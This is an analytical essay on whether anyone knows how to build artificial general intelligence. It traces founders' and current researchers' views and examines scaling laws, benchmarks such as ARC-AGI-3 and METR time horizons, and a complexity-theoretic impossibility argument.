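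Their hypothesis was the beginning of an explanation, and they presented it as an empirical claim that "could indeed be false". Their promising method was heuristic search, which already had a mixed record when they spoke.

Neural networks have made Newell and Simon's hypothesis harder to judge. A network's knowledge is spread across its weights, and a single weight usually stands for nothing in particular, which seems to count against the claim that symbols are necessary. A defender can reply that the network runs on an ordinary computer, which is a symbol system. But if that satisfies the hypothesis, then the hypothesis means little more than that a computer can run an intelligent program. Newell and Simon insisted that they were claiming something more specific about the architecture of intelligence.

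### What Shannon and McCarthy thought was missing

Claude Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, but by 1961 he was publicly stressing how far researchers were from meeting its central condition. In panel remarks that Muehlhauser quotes, he accepted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But he added that a machine imitating another usually runs much more slowly than the original, and that someone must first describe the original in complete detail. This "we cannot do for the human brain", he said, because nobody knew its circuitry or even how its individual components worked.

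In 1963 he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, the number of neurons he attributed to the brain, researchers would not know how to connect them. So one of AI's founders was already saying that nobody understood the brain well enough to build a copy. He was more hopeful about heuristic programming, which he believed was in its infancy, and expected remarkable advances from it within ten or twenty years. He also thought a computer suited to recognising patterns might be very difficult for people to invent and might need "very penetrating insights".

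Deep learning partly avoids Shannon's problem. Developers describe a learning procedure exactly and training finds the weights, so nobody has to describe the finished skill. The Dartmouth conjecture proved more useful for learning than for the other features of intelligence it covered.

John McCarthy was more pessimistic about the available ideas. In 1977 he told a journalist that future work would require "conceptual breakthroughs". He wanted "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and thought the work would take between five and 500 years. The order matters because the Manhattan Project built a weapon from physics that scientists already largely understood. McCarthy was saying that AI had no comparable theory yet, and that more money and engineers would not be enough until it did. He thought the field had neither a construction plan nor an explanation,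 and he doubted that existing methods were even a promising start.

His wide range is reasonable if the missing part is an idea, because nobody can predict when a discovery will come the way engineers can often estimate how long it will take to enlarge a working machine.

Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank held similar views during the expert-systems boom. According to a 1984 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, they argued that the new products mostly used programming techniques from about twenty years earlier, which cheaper computers had made practical. They thought significant advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

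### The retreat in the textbooks

As the early forecasts failed, textbook writers gave the field more modest aims. Haigh traces this shift in an article in *Communications of the ACM*. *Computers and Thought*, a 1963 anthology used as a textbook in early AI courses, opened with Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Placing that paper first made the chapters on games and theorem-proving look like steps towards a thinking machine. Patrick Winston's 1977 textbook instead defined AI's central goals as making computers more useful and understanding the principles that make intelligence possible. In 1983 Elaine Rich defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that, for the moment, people do better.

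Rich's definition lets researchers work on AI without a view on how to reach general intelligence. Once a computer beats people at chess, chess no longer counts as AI, and researchers move on to something else. The computer scientist Larry Tesler made the same point when he joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Haigh's claim that the dream of human-like intelligence "vanished from textbooks" is a little strong for the examples he gives, since Winston still wanted to know what makes intelligence possible. The change also extended beyond textbooks. In a 1995 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Nils Nilsson wrote that during the 1970s the field had turned from general problem-solving systems to expert programs, partly because general systems were very hard to build.

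Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and others revived the old ambition under the name AGI, which described a goal but not a method. Haigh credits Legg with popularizing the term. Over the next two decades, researchers who agreed about the goal disagreed completely about how to reach it.

### Altman's claim to know how

By about 2020, scaling had given companies a simple method. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, described its appeal in a November 2025 interview, published by Patel as *Ilya Sutskever*. If a company puts more data and computation into a larger network, it can be fairly sure of getting a better network. Sutskever said companies love this because it is a low-risk way to invest, whereas a manager who tells researchers to discover something may get nothing. An earlier interview, given while Sutskever was still at OpenAI, has a chapter that Patel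 headed "New ideas are overrated".

Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, a stronger claim than that scaling was promising. VentureBeat (2025) reported his post and two related statements. Altman told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during the new American president's term, which ends in January 2029. Stephen McAleer, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had written a few days earlier that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

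It is unclear what Altman was claiming OpenAI could build. VentureBeat gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while TIME presented his claim alongside the Charter's test of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. A machine could do most paid work better than people without being smarter in general. Altman has also called AGI a sloppy term, which makes his claim to know how to build it even harder to check.

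The post also did not describe a method that others could follow, so it still amounts to a claim to have a promising method. About two weeks later, Altman told fans to lower their expectations after they had taken hints from OpenAI's staff as signs that the company had already achieved AGI (Fortune, 2025).

Gary Marcus answered Altman the next day with a list of problems, some of which he had been writing about since 1998. Marcus argued that language models do well on material similar to their training data but can fail when the material changes slightly. He cited a study in which o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did 30 per cent worse on competition mathematics problems after researchers changed details such as the names of variables. He also said that the models make up facts because they have no separate, reliable records like those in a database. He saw no "principled"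 solution to any of these problems, though he did not claim to be completely certain that AGI was far off.

Marcus raises two objections. First, he demands a principled solution, which is close to demanding an explanation. Builders may not need one, just as Newcomen built his steam engine without a theory of heat. Second, he objects that models fail on unfamiliar problems. This is more serious because it casts doubt on whether scaling is a promising method at all. Better results on these problems could answer the second objection even if nobody could explain them.

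### What Sutskever and others think is missing

By the end of 2025, Sutskever no longer thought that more scale would be enough. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He accepted that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but did not believe it would transform everything.

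His main reason was that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever said current models resemble the first, only more so. He thought companies made this worse, perhaps unintentionally, by designing training exercises that resemble the tests they want a new model to do well on.

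Sutskever also discussed value functions, a partial improvement to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the simplest version, a program that spends a thousand steps on a bad approach to a mathematical problem learns nothing until it submits an answer, and the final score then counts for or against every step. A value function estimates along the way how well the attempt is going. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that an earlier move was bad, without waiting for the end of the game.

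Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them. Value functions are therefore not the missing idea. When Patel asked how machines could learn as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions but could not discuss them freely, because companies now keep such ideas to themselves. He still expected systems that learn like people within five to twenty years. He may have a promising method, but outsiders cannot check it.

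Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents still couldn't do several things, including keep learning from what people tell them, but he expected researchers to overcome these problems gradually.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named similar gaps while shortening his forecasts. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he said in April 2026 that systems still needed to learn continuously, remember better and reason more consistently. In December 2025 he had put AGI five to ten years away. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and by October his estimate was two to three years. Tom's Guide links his growing confidence partly to progress with agents, but does not report that he considered the missing abilities solved.

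Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's systems AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years earlier. But he thought they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs, as reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

These four researchers broadly agree that current systems learn too little from experience, or learn from it too inefficiently. Their agreement is better evidence than a general feeling that something is missing, but their opinions are not independent. Sutskever and Karpathy worked together at OpenAI, Hassabis and Vinyals work for the same company, and all four follow much the same research.

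Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the usual route more firmly. In March 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, AFP quoted him as saying that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). He has since moved to AMI Labs to work on a different kind of system. According to The Decoder, he said in 2026 that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that stored knowledge and learned skills are not enough. He thinks the leading companies have the wrong method, but he doesn't think that nobody has a promising one.

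Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also turned against language models. People often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in favour of scaling because it argues that methods which exploit more computation eventually win. R&D World reports that Sutton, in a message that Marcus quoted with delight, praised Marcus for arguing "again and again" that language models have limits. Sutton can consistently believe that computation is decisive and that language models use it in the wrong way.

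### Leaving the remaining steps to machines

OpenAI also aims to build a machine that will find the missing ideas. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's staff would not need to know every step to AGI if they could build a system that could work out the rest.

The strategy is old. The Dartmouth proposal listed self-improvement among its topics, and I. J. Good's 1962 forecast depended on people building a machine good enough to design its own successor. The strategy is a promising way to get a plan for building artificial general intelligence, so anyone who doubts it has to doubt either that people can build the automated researcher or that the researcher will find such a plan.

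Both doubts concern the abilities that Sutskever, Hassabis and Vinyals find missing. If original research requires learning from failed experiments over many months, people would have to solve continual learning before they had a fully capable automated researcher, and OpenAI's strategy would not spare them the hardest step. But if much of the work is writing code, running experiments and comparing results, a machine that can't learn this way might still speed up human researchers enough for them to find the missing idea sooner. The strategy can therefore help even if the machine never works entirely alone, though nobody can then promise how long the remaining discovery will take.

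### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and, speaking for himself, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

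If they are right, OpenAI has a plan for building artificial general intelligence, since it could repeat whatever it did to make Astra. These are therefore the strongest claims any builders have made about the route. Their meaning depends on a definition that the speakers did not give, and the speakers' earlier remarks show how much that could matter.

R&D World reported that Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman earlier in 2026 that AGI existed. His example was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at "0%", so his standard for AGI doesn't require a system to be able to do what he and his employees have done.

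Brockman said in the same period that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. He described current systems as "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks but unable to do some very basic ones. He expected AGI within a couple of years. It would still be jagged, he said, but even its weakest abilities would be good enough for almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This standard is more demanding than Huang's example, though it leaves out physical work. In September he did not say whether Astra met it.

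It can also be unclear which system a claim refers to. Soon after Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI presented a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped verify it. It would be a mistake to credit Astra with everything OpenAI's systems can do together.

Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to a test he had designed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Under the test, success on at least eight of ten very different tasks counts as strong evidence of generality. Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If AGI means matching a person, a system doesn't need to do more than Goertzel can, so his remark about creativity is the more relevant criticism.

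Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived years before Astra, is unusual in offering something close to an explanation. He argues that predicting the next word requires a system to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, so a machine that masters language gains much broader abilities. In people, brain damage can destroy language but leave the ability to play chess or do mathematics intact. He says language models have no such clean separation. His theory could explain why training on a single task produced a general system, but not how such a system would reach a particular standard of skill, which he regards as a separate matter.

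### Who says that no one knows how?

The claim that no one knows how to build AGI has no single author. AI researchers raised an early version when the field was new. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they asked how they could make a machine think like a human if they didn't know how humans think, and most expected to solve this problem within a few years. Computer scientists who did not want to copy the brain later answered that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

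The best-known recent version of the claim comes from Sutskever, who told Patel that the discussion was difficult partly because it concerned "systems that don't exist, that we don't know how to build". They were talking about how to make future systems safe, and he meant that people find such systems hard to imagine. Critics quote the remark as an admission that the whole enterprise is guesswork. In the same interview, however, he expected machines that learn like people within twenty years, so he thought a way to build them could be found, even though no one knew it yet.

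The main speakers deny different things:

| Speaker | What the speaker says is missing | What this denies |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1961 | A detailed description of the brain | An explanation good enough to copy it |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Conceptual breakthroughs | A construction plan, an explanation and perhaps a promising method |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Principled solutions to long-known problems | An explanation, and scaling as a promising method |
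| LeCun, March 2025 | Something other than larger language models | Scaling alone as a promising method |
| Hanna and Bender, June 2025 | A precise meaning for "AGI" | That the claim has a definite subject |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | A known way to build systems that learn as people do | A construction plan |

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender reject the question of whether anyone knows how to build AGI. They write that the term does not refer to "any particular imminent technology", and that its definitions mainly suit the people trying to build it. They note that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he has no short definition of AGI. If Hanna and Bender are right, "we know how to build AGI" and "no one knows how to build AGI" are both too vague to be true or false. But their objection does not apply to claims that use a precise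 standard, such as the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues.

Sutskever said that nobody has a construction plan. Most people who repeat the slogan conclude from this that nobody has a promising method either. Of the speakers in the table, McCarthy came closest to saying so, but he was talking about the methods of 1977. Marcus rejects scaling but believes in systems that combine several specialised parts. His favourite example is AlphaFold 3, a DeepMind program that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. He also doubts that AGI is the right goal at present. LeCun is building his own alternative, and Sutskever says he has ideas he will not disclose.

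### What the speakers stand to gain

Nearly everyone who makes a prominent statement about the route has some interest in how people receive it. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told AFP that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". A commenter on Marcus's post argued that OpenAI has told investors for years that language models lead to AGI, so it would have to sound optimistic whatever its results were.

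That reduces what outsiders can learn from OpenAI's confidence, though it doesn't show that OpenAI is wrong. Suppose an executive would have a 90 per cent chance of expressing confidence if the company's method were going to work, and a 75 per cent chance if it were not. Hearing that confidence should then multiply the odds that the method will work by 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. Someone who had thought the chances even would move only to about 55 per cent. An admission that something important is missing deserves more weight, because a company has less reason to make it when it isn't true.

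Huang's interest is even more direct, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need. Contracts can also depend on the word AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it, so in October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had. An executive's remark in an interview that "we're there" doesn't go through that procedure, so it should carry less weight than a formal declaration.

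A warning about AI can also serve as advertising for it. In 2023 hundreds of machine-learning experts signed a statement warning of extinction. Haigh regards it as "critihype", criticism that makes a technology seem more powerful by calling it dangerous. But advertising cannot explain every warning, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whom Barfield cites as prominent academics, have issued similar ones.

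Hassabis has acknowledged a different motive, saying he used urgent language partly so that governments, economists and the public would take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide. In 1982 Winston recalled that AI researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce. Today's companies make similar claims with hundreds of billions of dollars at their disposal, so the exaggeration seems to persist whether or not money is scarce.

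The sceptics have interests too. Marcus has staked much of his reputation on the limits of neural networks, and he would lose some of it if larger language models turned out to be enough to reach AGI. LeCun needs investors to believe that the leading companies are taking the wrong approach. François Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize, which runs a test of how well machines solve unfamiliar problems. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026), he has said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet's test becomes more important if people accept that ordinary language models are a distraction.

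Sutskever's position is harder to classify. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised about 3 billion dollars, and its investors presumably don't want to hear him admit that nobody knows how to build what they are funding. But a new age of research would suit a small company with good ideas better than one in which the company with the largest data centre wins.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, suggested to AFP that researchers who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that develop them. If so, opinion could differ between laboratories and universities even if everyone were sincere. Agreement within a company would also add little evidence, because people who already held that opinion were more likely to join.

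Hassabis's list of missing abilities is more useful than his dates for judging whether anyone knows the route to AGI. He listed those abilities while arguing that AGI was close, and other people can test whether his systems still lack them.

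## Tests of current systems and limits from theory: is a route known?

Some abilities that researchers said AI systems lacked in 2025 have improved a great deal, but no published test shows that machines can keep learning from experience as people do. Theoretical results are less conclusive than people on either side claim. Companies build larger models partly because of scaling laws, which are curves fitted to past results, and the best-known proof that learning from data can't produce human-like intelligence relies on an assumption that nobody has justified.

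### How scaling laws work

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers find one by training many networks and fitting a curve to their errors. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this at OpenAI with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

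They measured an error called loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

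For models with plenty of data, the fitted formula is:

*L(N) = (K/N)ᵅ*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *K* is about 8.8 × 10¹³ and *α* is about 0.076. With 1.5 billion parameters, *K/N* is about 58,700, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. With ten times as many parameters, the loss is 1.93, which is 16 per cent lower because 10⁻⁰·⁰⁷⁶ is about 0.84. The probability the model typically assigns to the right token rises from one in ten to about one in seven.

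Another tenfold increase removes 16 per cent of the remaining loss, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that each doubling lowers the loss by only a few per cent. The curve was still useful to companies because they could train small models cheaply and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it.

The formula does not explain why loss falls this way. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules, and hoped someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics". They acknowledged that without such a theory it was hard to know when to trust the laws. They also estimated that their formulas must fail at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, where the loss predicted from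 computation would drop below the lowest loss their formula for data allowed.

Part of their advice failed much sooner. They recommended that a company with ten times the computation make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The earlier team had used one training schedule for every model, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

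Hoffmann's team at DeepMind tested its own formula by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but a fifth as much data, and it did better on a large range of tasks. The formula also had a new term:

*L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

*D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants the researchers fit to the results. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Adding parameters shrinks the second term and adding data shrinks the third, but *E* stays the same.

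A scaling law fitted to one family of models may not fit another. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that researchers usually hold the architecture and training data constant, and that the shape of the curve can depend on both the architecture and the range of sizes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

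### Why lower loss is not the same as more ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one skill may barely affect it. Suppose 10 tokens in every 10,000 are answers to arithmetic problems, and a new model gives each right answer a probability of 90 per cent where the old one gave it 1 per cent. The new model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss is only about 0.0045 lower. Loss can also fall with little change in any one skill, because a model has become slightly better at guessing common phrases.

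If the unavoidable part of the loss, *E*, is 1.7, a fall in the total loss from 2.3 to 2.0 removes half of the error that any model could remove, although the total falls by only 13 per cent. No one knows in advance which skills a model would gain by removing the other half.

Kaplan and colleagues raised this problem themselves, writing that it was still unclear whether lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks, and that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes in ability. The formulas of 2020 and 2022 also describe only training on text. Today's leading models then go through reinforcement learning and use extra computation to reason before they answer, and the formulas don't cover how either affects their abilities. A forecast of AGI based on a loss curve therefore also needs evidence of how loss relates to ability, which researchers have to establish by testing.

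### ARC-AGI-3

Symbolic programs of the early 1970s did well on problems with toy blocks and poorly on anything larger, so a useful test needs problems that the system's makers did not prepare it for. The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be such a test. It places an AI system in a small, unfamiliar environment without instructions. The system has to try actions, work out their effects, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

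People can solve all of the test's environments. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. AGI Society adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

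On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that shows the model each situation and carries out its moves. This harness preserves Astra's reasoning from one request to the next. A person who forgot their reasoning between moves would play worse too, so the higher score may be closer to what Astra can do in a product that OpenAI has designed around it. The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparisons because ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model alike. The difference between the scores shows how much a result can depend on software outside the network.

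The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months is the best evidence against Marcus's objection that these systems fail on unfamiliar problems, but it is not conclusive. Once the format was public, companies could train their models on similar games, even though ARC Prize does not publish the ones it uses for verified scores. The environments are also tiny compared with an office or a laboratory, and ARC Prize warns against taking a perfect score as proof of AGI.

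### Task lengths and their limits

METR tests models on longer tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on the tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 3 hours and 34 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

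METR gives no exact number for that model because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data. It had also found a problem in its statistical method in March, and fixing it lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizons have clearly grown a great deal, but METR can no longer measure precisely how fast they are growing.

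This growth could come from making fewer mistakes, without any new kind of ability. If a single mistake ruins a task, a system that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps, so a tenfold cut in errors makes the horizon ten times longer. The calculation is only a rough guide, because real systems can notice and repair some mistakes, but it explains why steady gains in reliability can look like a sudden jump in ability.

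A 50 per cent success rate is also a low standard for most jobs. At an 80 per cent success rate, METR's highest result of May 2026 was just over three hours.

### Work that still needs people

Real projects are messier than METR's tasks, since the goal may be unclear and nobody has written an automatic test for the result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. An intervention may be a brief correction, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did. But a system that needs someone to watch it is not autonomous in the sense of OpenAI's Charter.

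In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that running experiments has become easier for machines than judging what the experiments prove.

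Mathematics is the main exception. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If even a modest share of the new results hold up and matter to mathematicians, it will be hard to argue that these systems produce nothing original. But a system can practise mathematics with a reliable way to check whether its answers are correct, which most research lacks.

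The AAAI report explains why that judge is so important. It distinguishes formal reasoning, which guarantees a correct conclusion from correct premises, from the "plausible" reasoning of language models, which offers no such guarantee. Combining a language model with a proof checker supplies the guarantee in mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent checker for a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

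### Can people trust the scores?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who have argued for years that AGI is impossible, think rising test scores prove little. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they attribute the rise to test questions that leak into training data, badly constructed tests and companies that optimise for the score.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability after an audit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The auditors also reviewed 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. Leaked problems raise a model's score but faulty tests lower it, so the errors don't all favour the companies.

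In the AAAI's 2025 survey, 75 per cent of those who answered the question agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back research, and 8 per cent disagreed. The AAAI report also warned that benchmark results may not carry over to new subjects.

These faults are a reason to ignore small differences between models. They are a much weaker explanation for the rise on ARC-AGI-3, whose verified scores come from environments the companies have not seen, or for Lean proofs that a computer has checked. It is harder to tell whether success on such tests extends to abilities that nobody has tested well.

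### The abilities that were missing in 2025

The AAAI report of March 2025 listed long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory and causal reasoning among the abilities that AI systems lacked. Progress on them has since been very uneven.

Planning has improved most. ARC-AGI-3 requires it, and a system must keep track of many dependent steps to complete a software task that takes a person twelve hours. The remaining gap is in longer and less well-defined projects, where people still intervene often. There is little evidence about plans that last for months.

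Causal reasoning means working out what an action would change, rather than noticing what usually occurs together. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down will not bring rain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that language models cannot reason about such interventions. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classifies this argument as a claim about what models can learn. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 counts against Pearl's view, because a player has to discover what each action does. However, the test uses small worlds where the player can experiment freely. A doctor who must infer a drug's effect from incomplete records has a harder problem, and a high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a model could solve it.

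Episodic memory is the memory of particular past events, such as what a client objected to last Tuesday. Developers have partly substituted for it with software that saves notes and puts the relevant ones back into the model's input. The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that keeping a record helps a great deal within one task. Over months of work, the system would also have to find the right note among thousands and recognise when it was out of date. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, and none of the Astra results described here measures this ability directly.

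Continual learning has changed the least. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training. If a user corrects the model, the correction can affect later answers because it remains in the model's input, but the weights do not change. Retraining on new material is possible but expensive, and it can damage older skills. Although Hassabis and Vinyals had a commercial incentive to say they had closed this gap, both still named it in the spring of 2026.

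How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. A company could give a system with fixed weights very good notes and replace it with a better-trained version every few months. That might be enough for it to do most paid work, and so to meet OpenAI's definition, even if it would fail a test that required every human mental ability.

### Astra against the proposed tests of AGI

After Brockman and Huang said that AGI had arrived, AGI Society compared the public evidence on Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. These tests reflect very different ideas of general intelligence. They include Turing's imitation game, which is a typed conversation; Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for.

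Astra's results bear on only some of these. OpenAI reports 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line tasks. A mathematician who could solve nearly all of the FrontierMath problems would probably be able to use a computer too. This unevenness is the "jagged" pattern that Brockman described earlier in the year. None of these tests covers physical tasks, such as working in a kitchen.

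For both the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models rather than a new test of Astra. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it originates something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Developers can seldom trace why a neural network produced a particular sentence, so their ignorance might help it pass, whether or not it shows the creativity that the test's inventors presumably wanted to find.

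### How a network can work without an explanation

Backpropagation adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, whatever the task, so developers don't have to understand the skill the network learns. A breeder can likewise produce faster horses without knowing which genes matter.

Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. These universal approximation theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them or specify how much data it would take. Newell and Simon's hypothesis had a similar gap, since they asserted that a suitable program existed but didn't identify it.

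Whether training finds good weights depends partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others. Networks designed for images check every part of a picture for the same small patterns. This suits photographs, because a cat looks like a cat wherever it appears in the frame, but it would be useless for data without such structure. Developers usually discover by experiment that a bias suits a subject, and a full explanation may come much later or not at all.

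Without a theory, the makers of Astra can't derive which abilities the next model will have. A theory might also reveal limits that no amount of training can overcome, and some researchers believe they have already found one.

### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They conclude that any systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

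A problem is intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows so fast with the problem's size that faster computers help very little. The searches that Lighthill criticised had this kind of growth.

The argument imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real company. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Human-like behaviour consists of responding suitably to situations. Dr Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person did, from a distribution called *D*.
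2. She has to find a program of limited length that responds suitably more often than chance. If 2 out of 10 possible responses are suitable, guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and her program only has to beat that by a meaningful margin.
3. Suppose she had an efficient method of finding such programs. She could then use it to solve another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem she receives examples and has to decide whether some short program predicts them perfectly or whether no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. She would run her method and check the resulting program on new examples. If it beat chance, a perfect program would exist.
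4. Computer scientists have shown that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, given assumptions that most of them accept.
5. Her efficient method therefore can't exist. Real engineers have worse data and less time, so their task must be at least as hard.

The fourth premise is well supported, and the second makes Dr Ingenia's goal look generously easy. The trouble is in the third.

### Guerzhoy's reply

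Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that *D* changes its meaning during the argument. It begins as the distribution of human situations and behaviour, but in the third step it becomes any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. Dr Ingenia's method might work on human behaviour and fail on those other distributions, in which case she could not use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

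If *D* means any such distribution, the proof works but shows only that no efficient method can learn everything an efficient program can do, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The hash functions used in cryptography, for instance, are designed to scramble their inputs, and nobody expects to learn them from examples. Human behaviour is far more orderly, as when chess players make legal moves.

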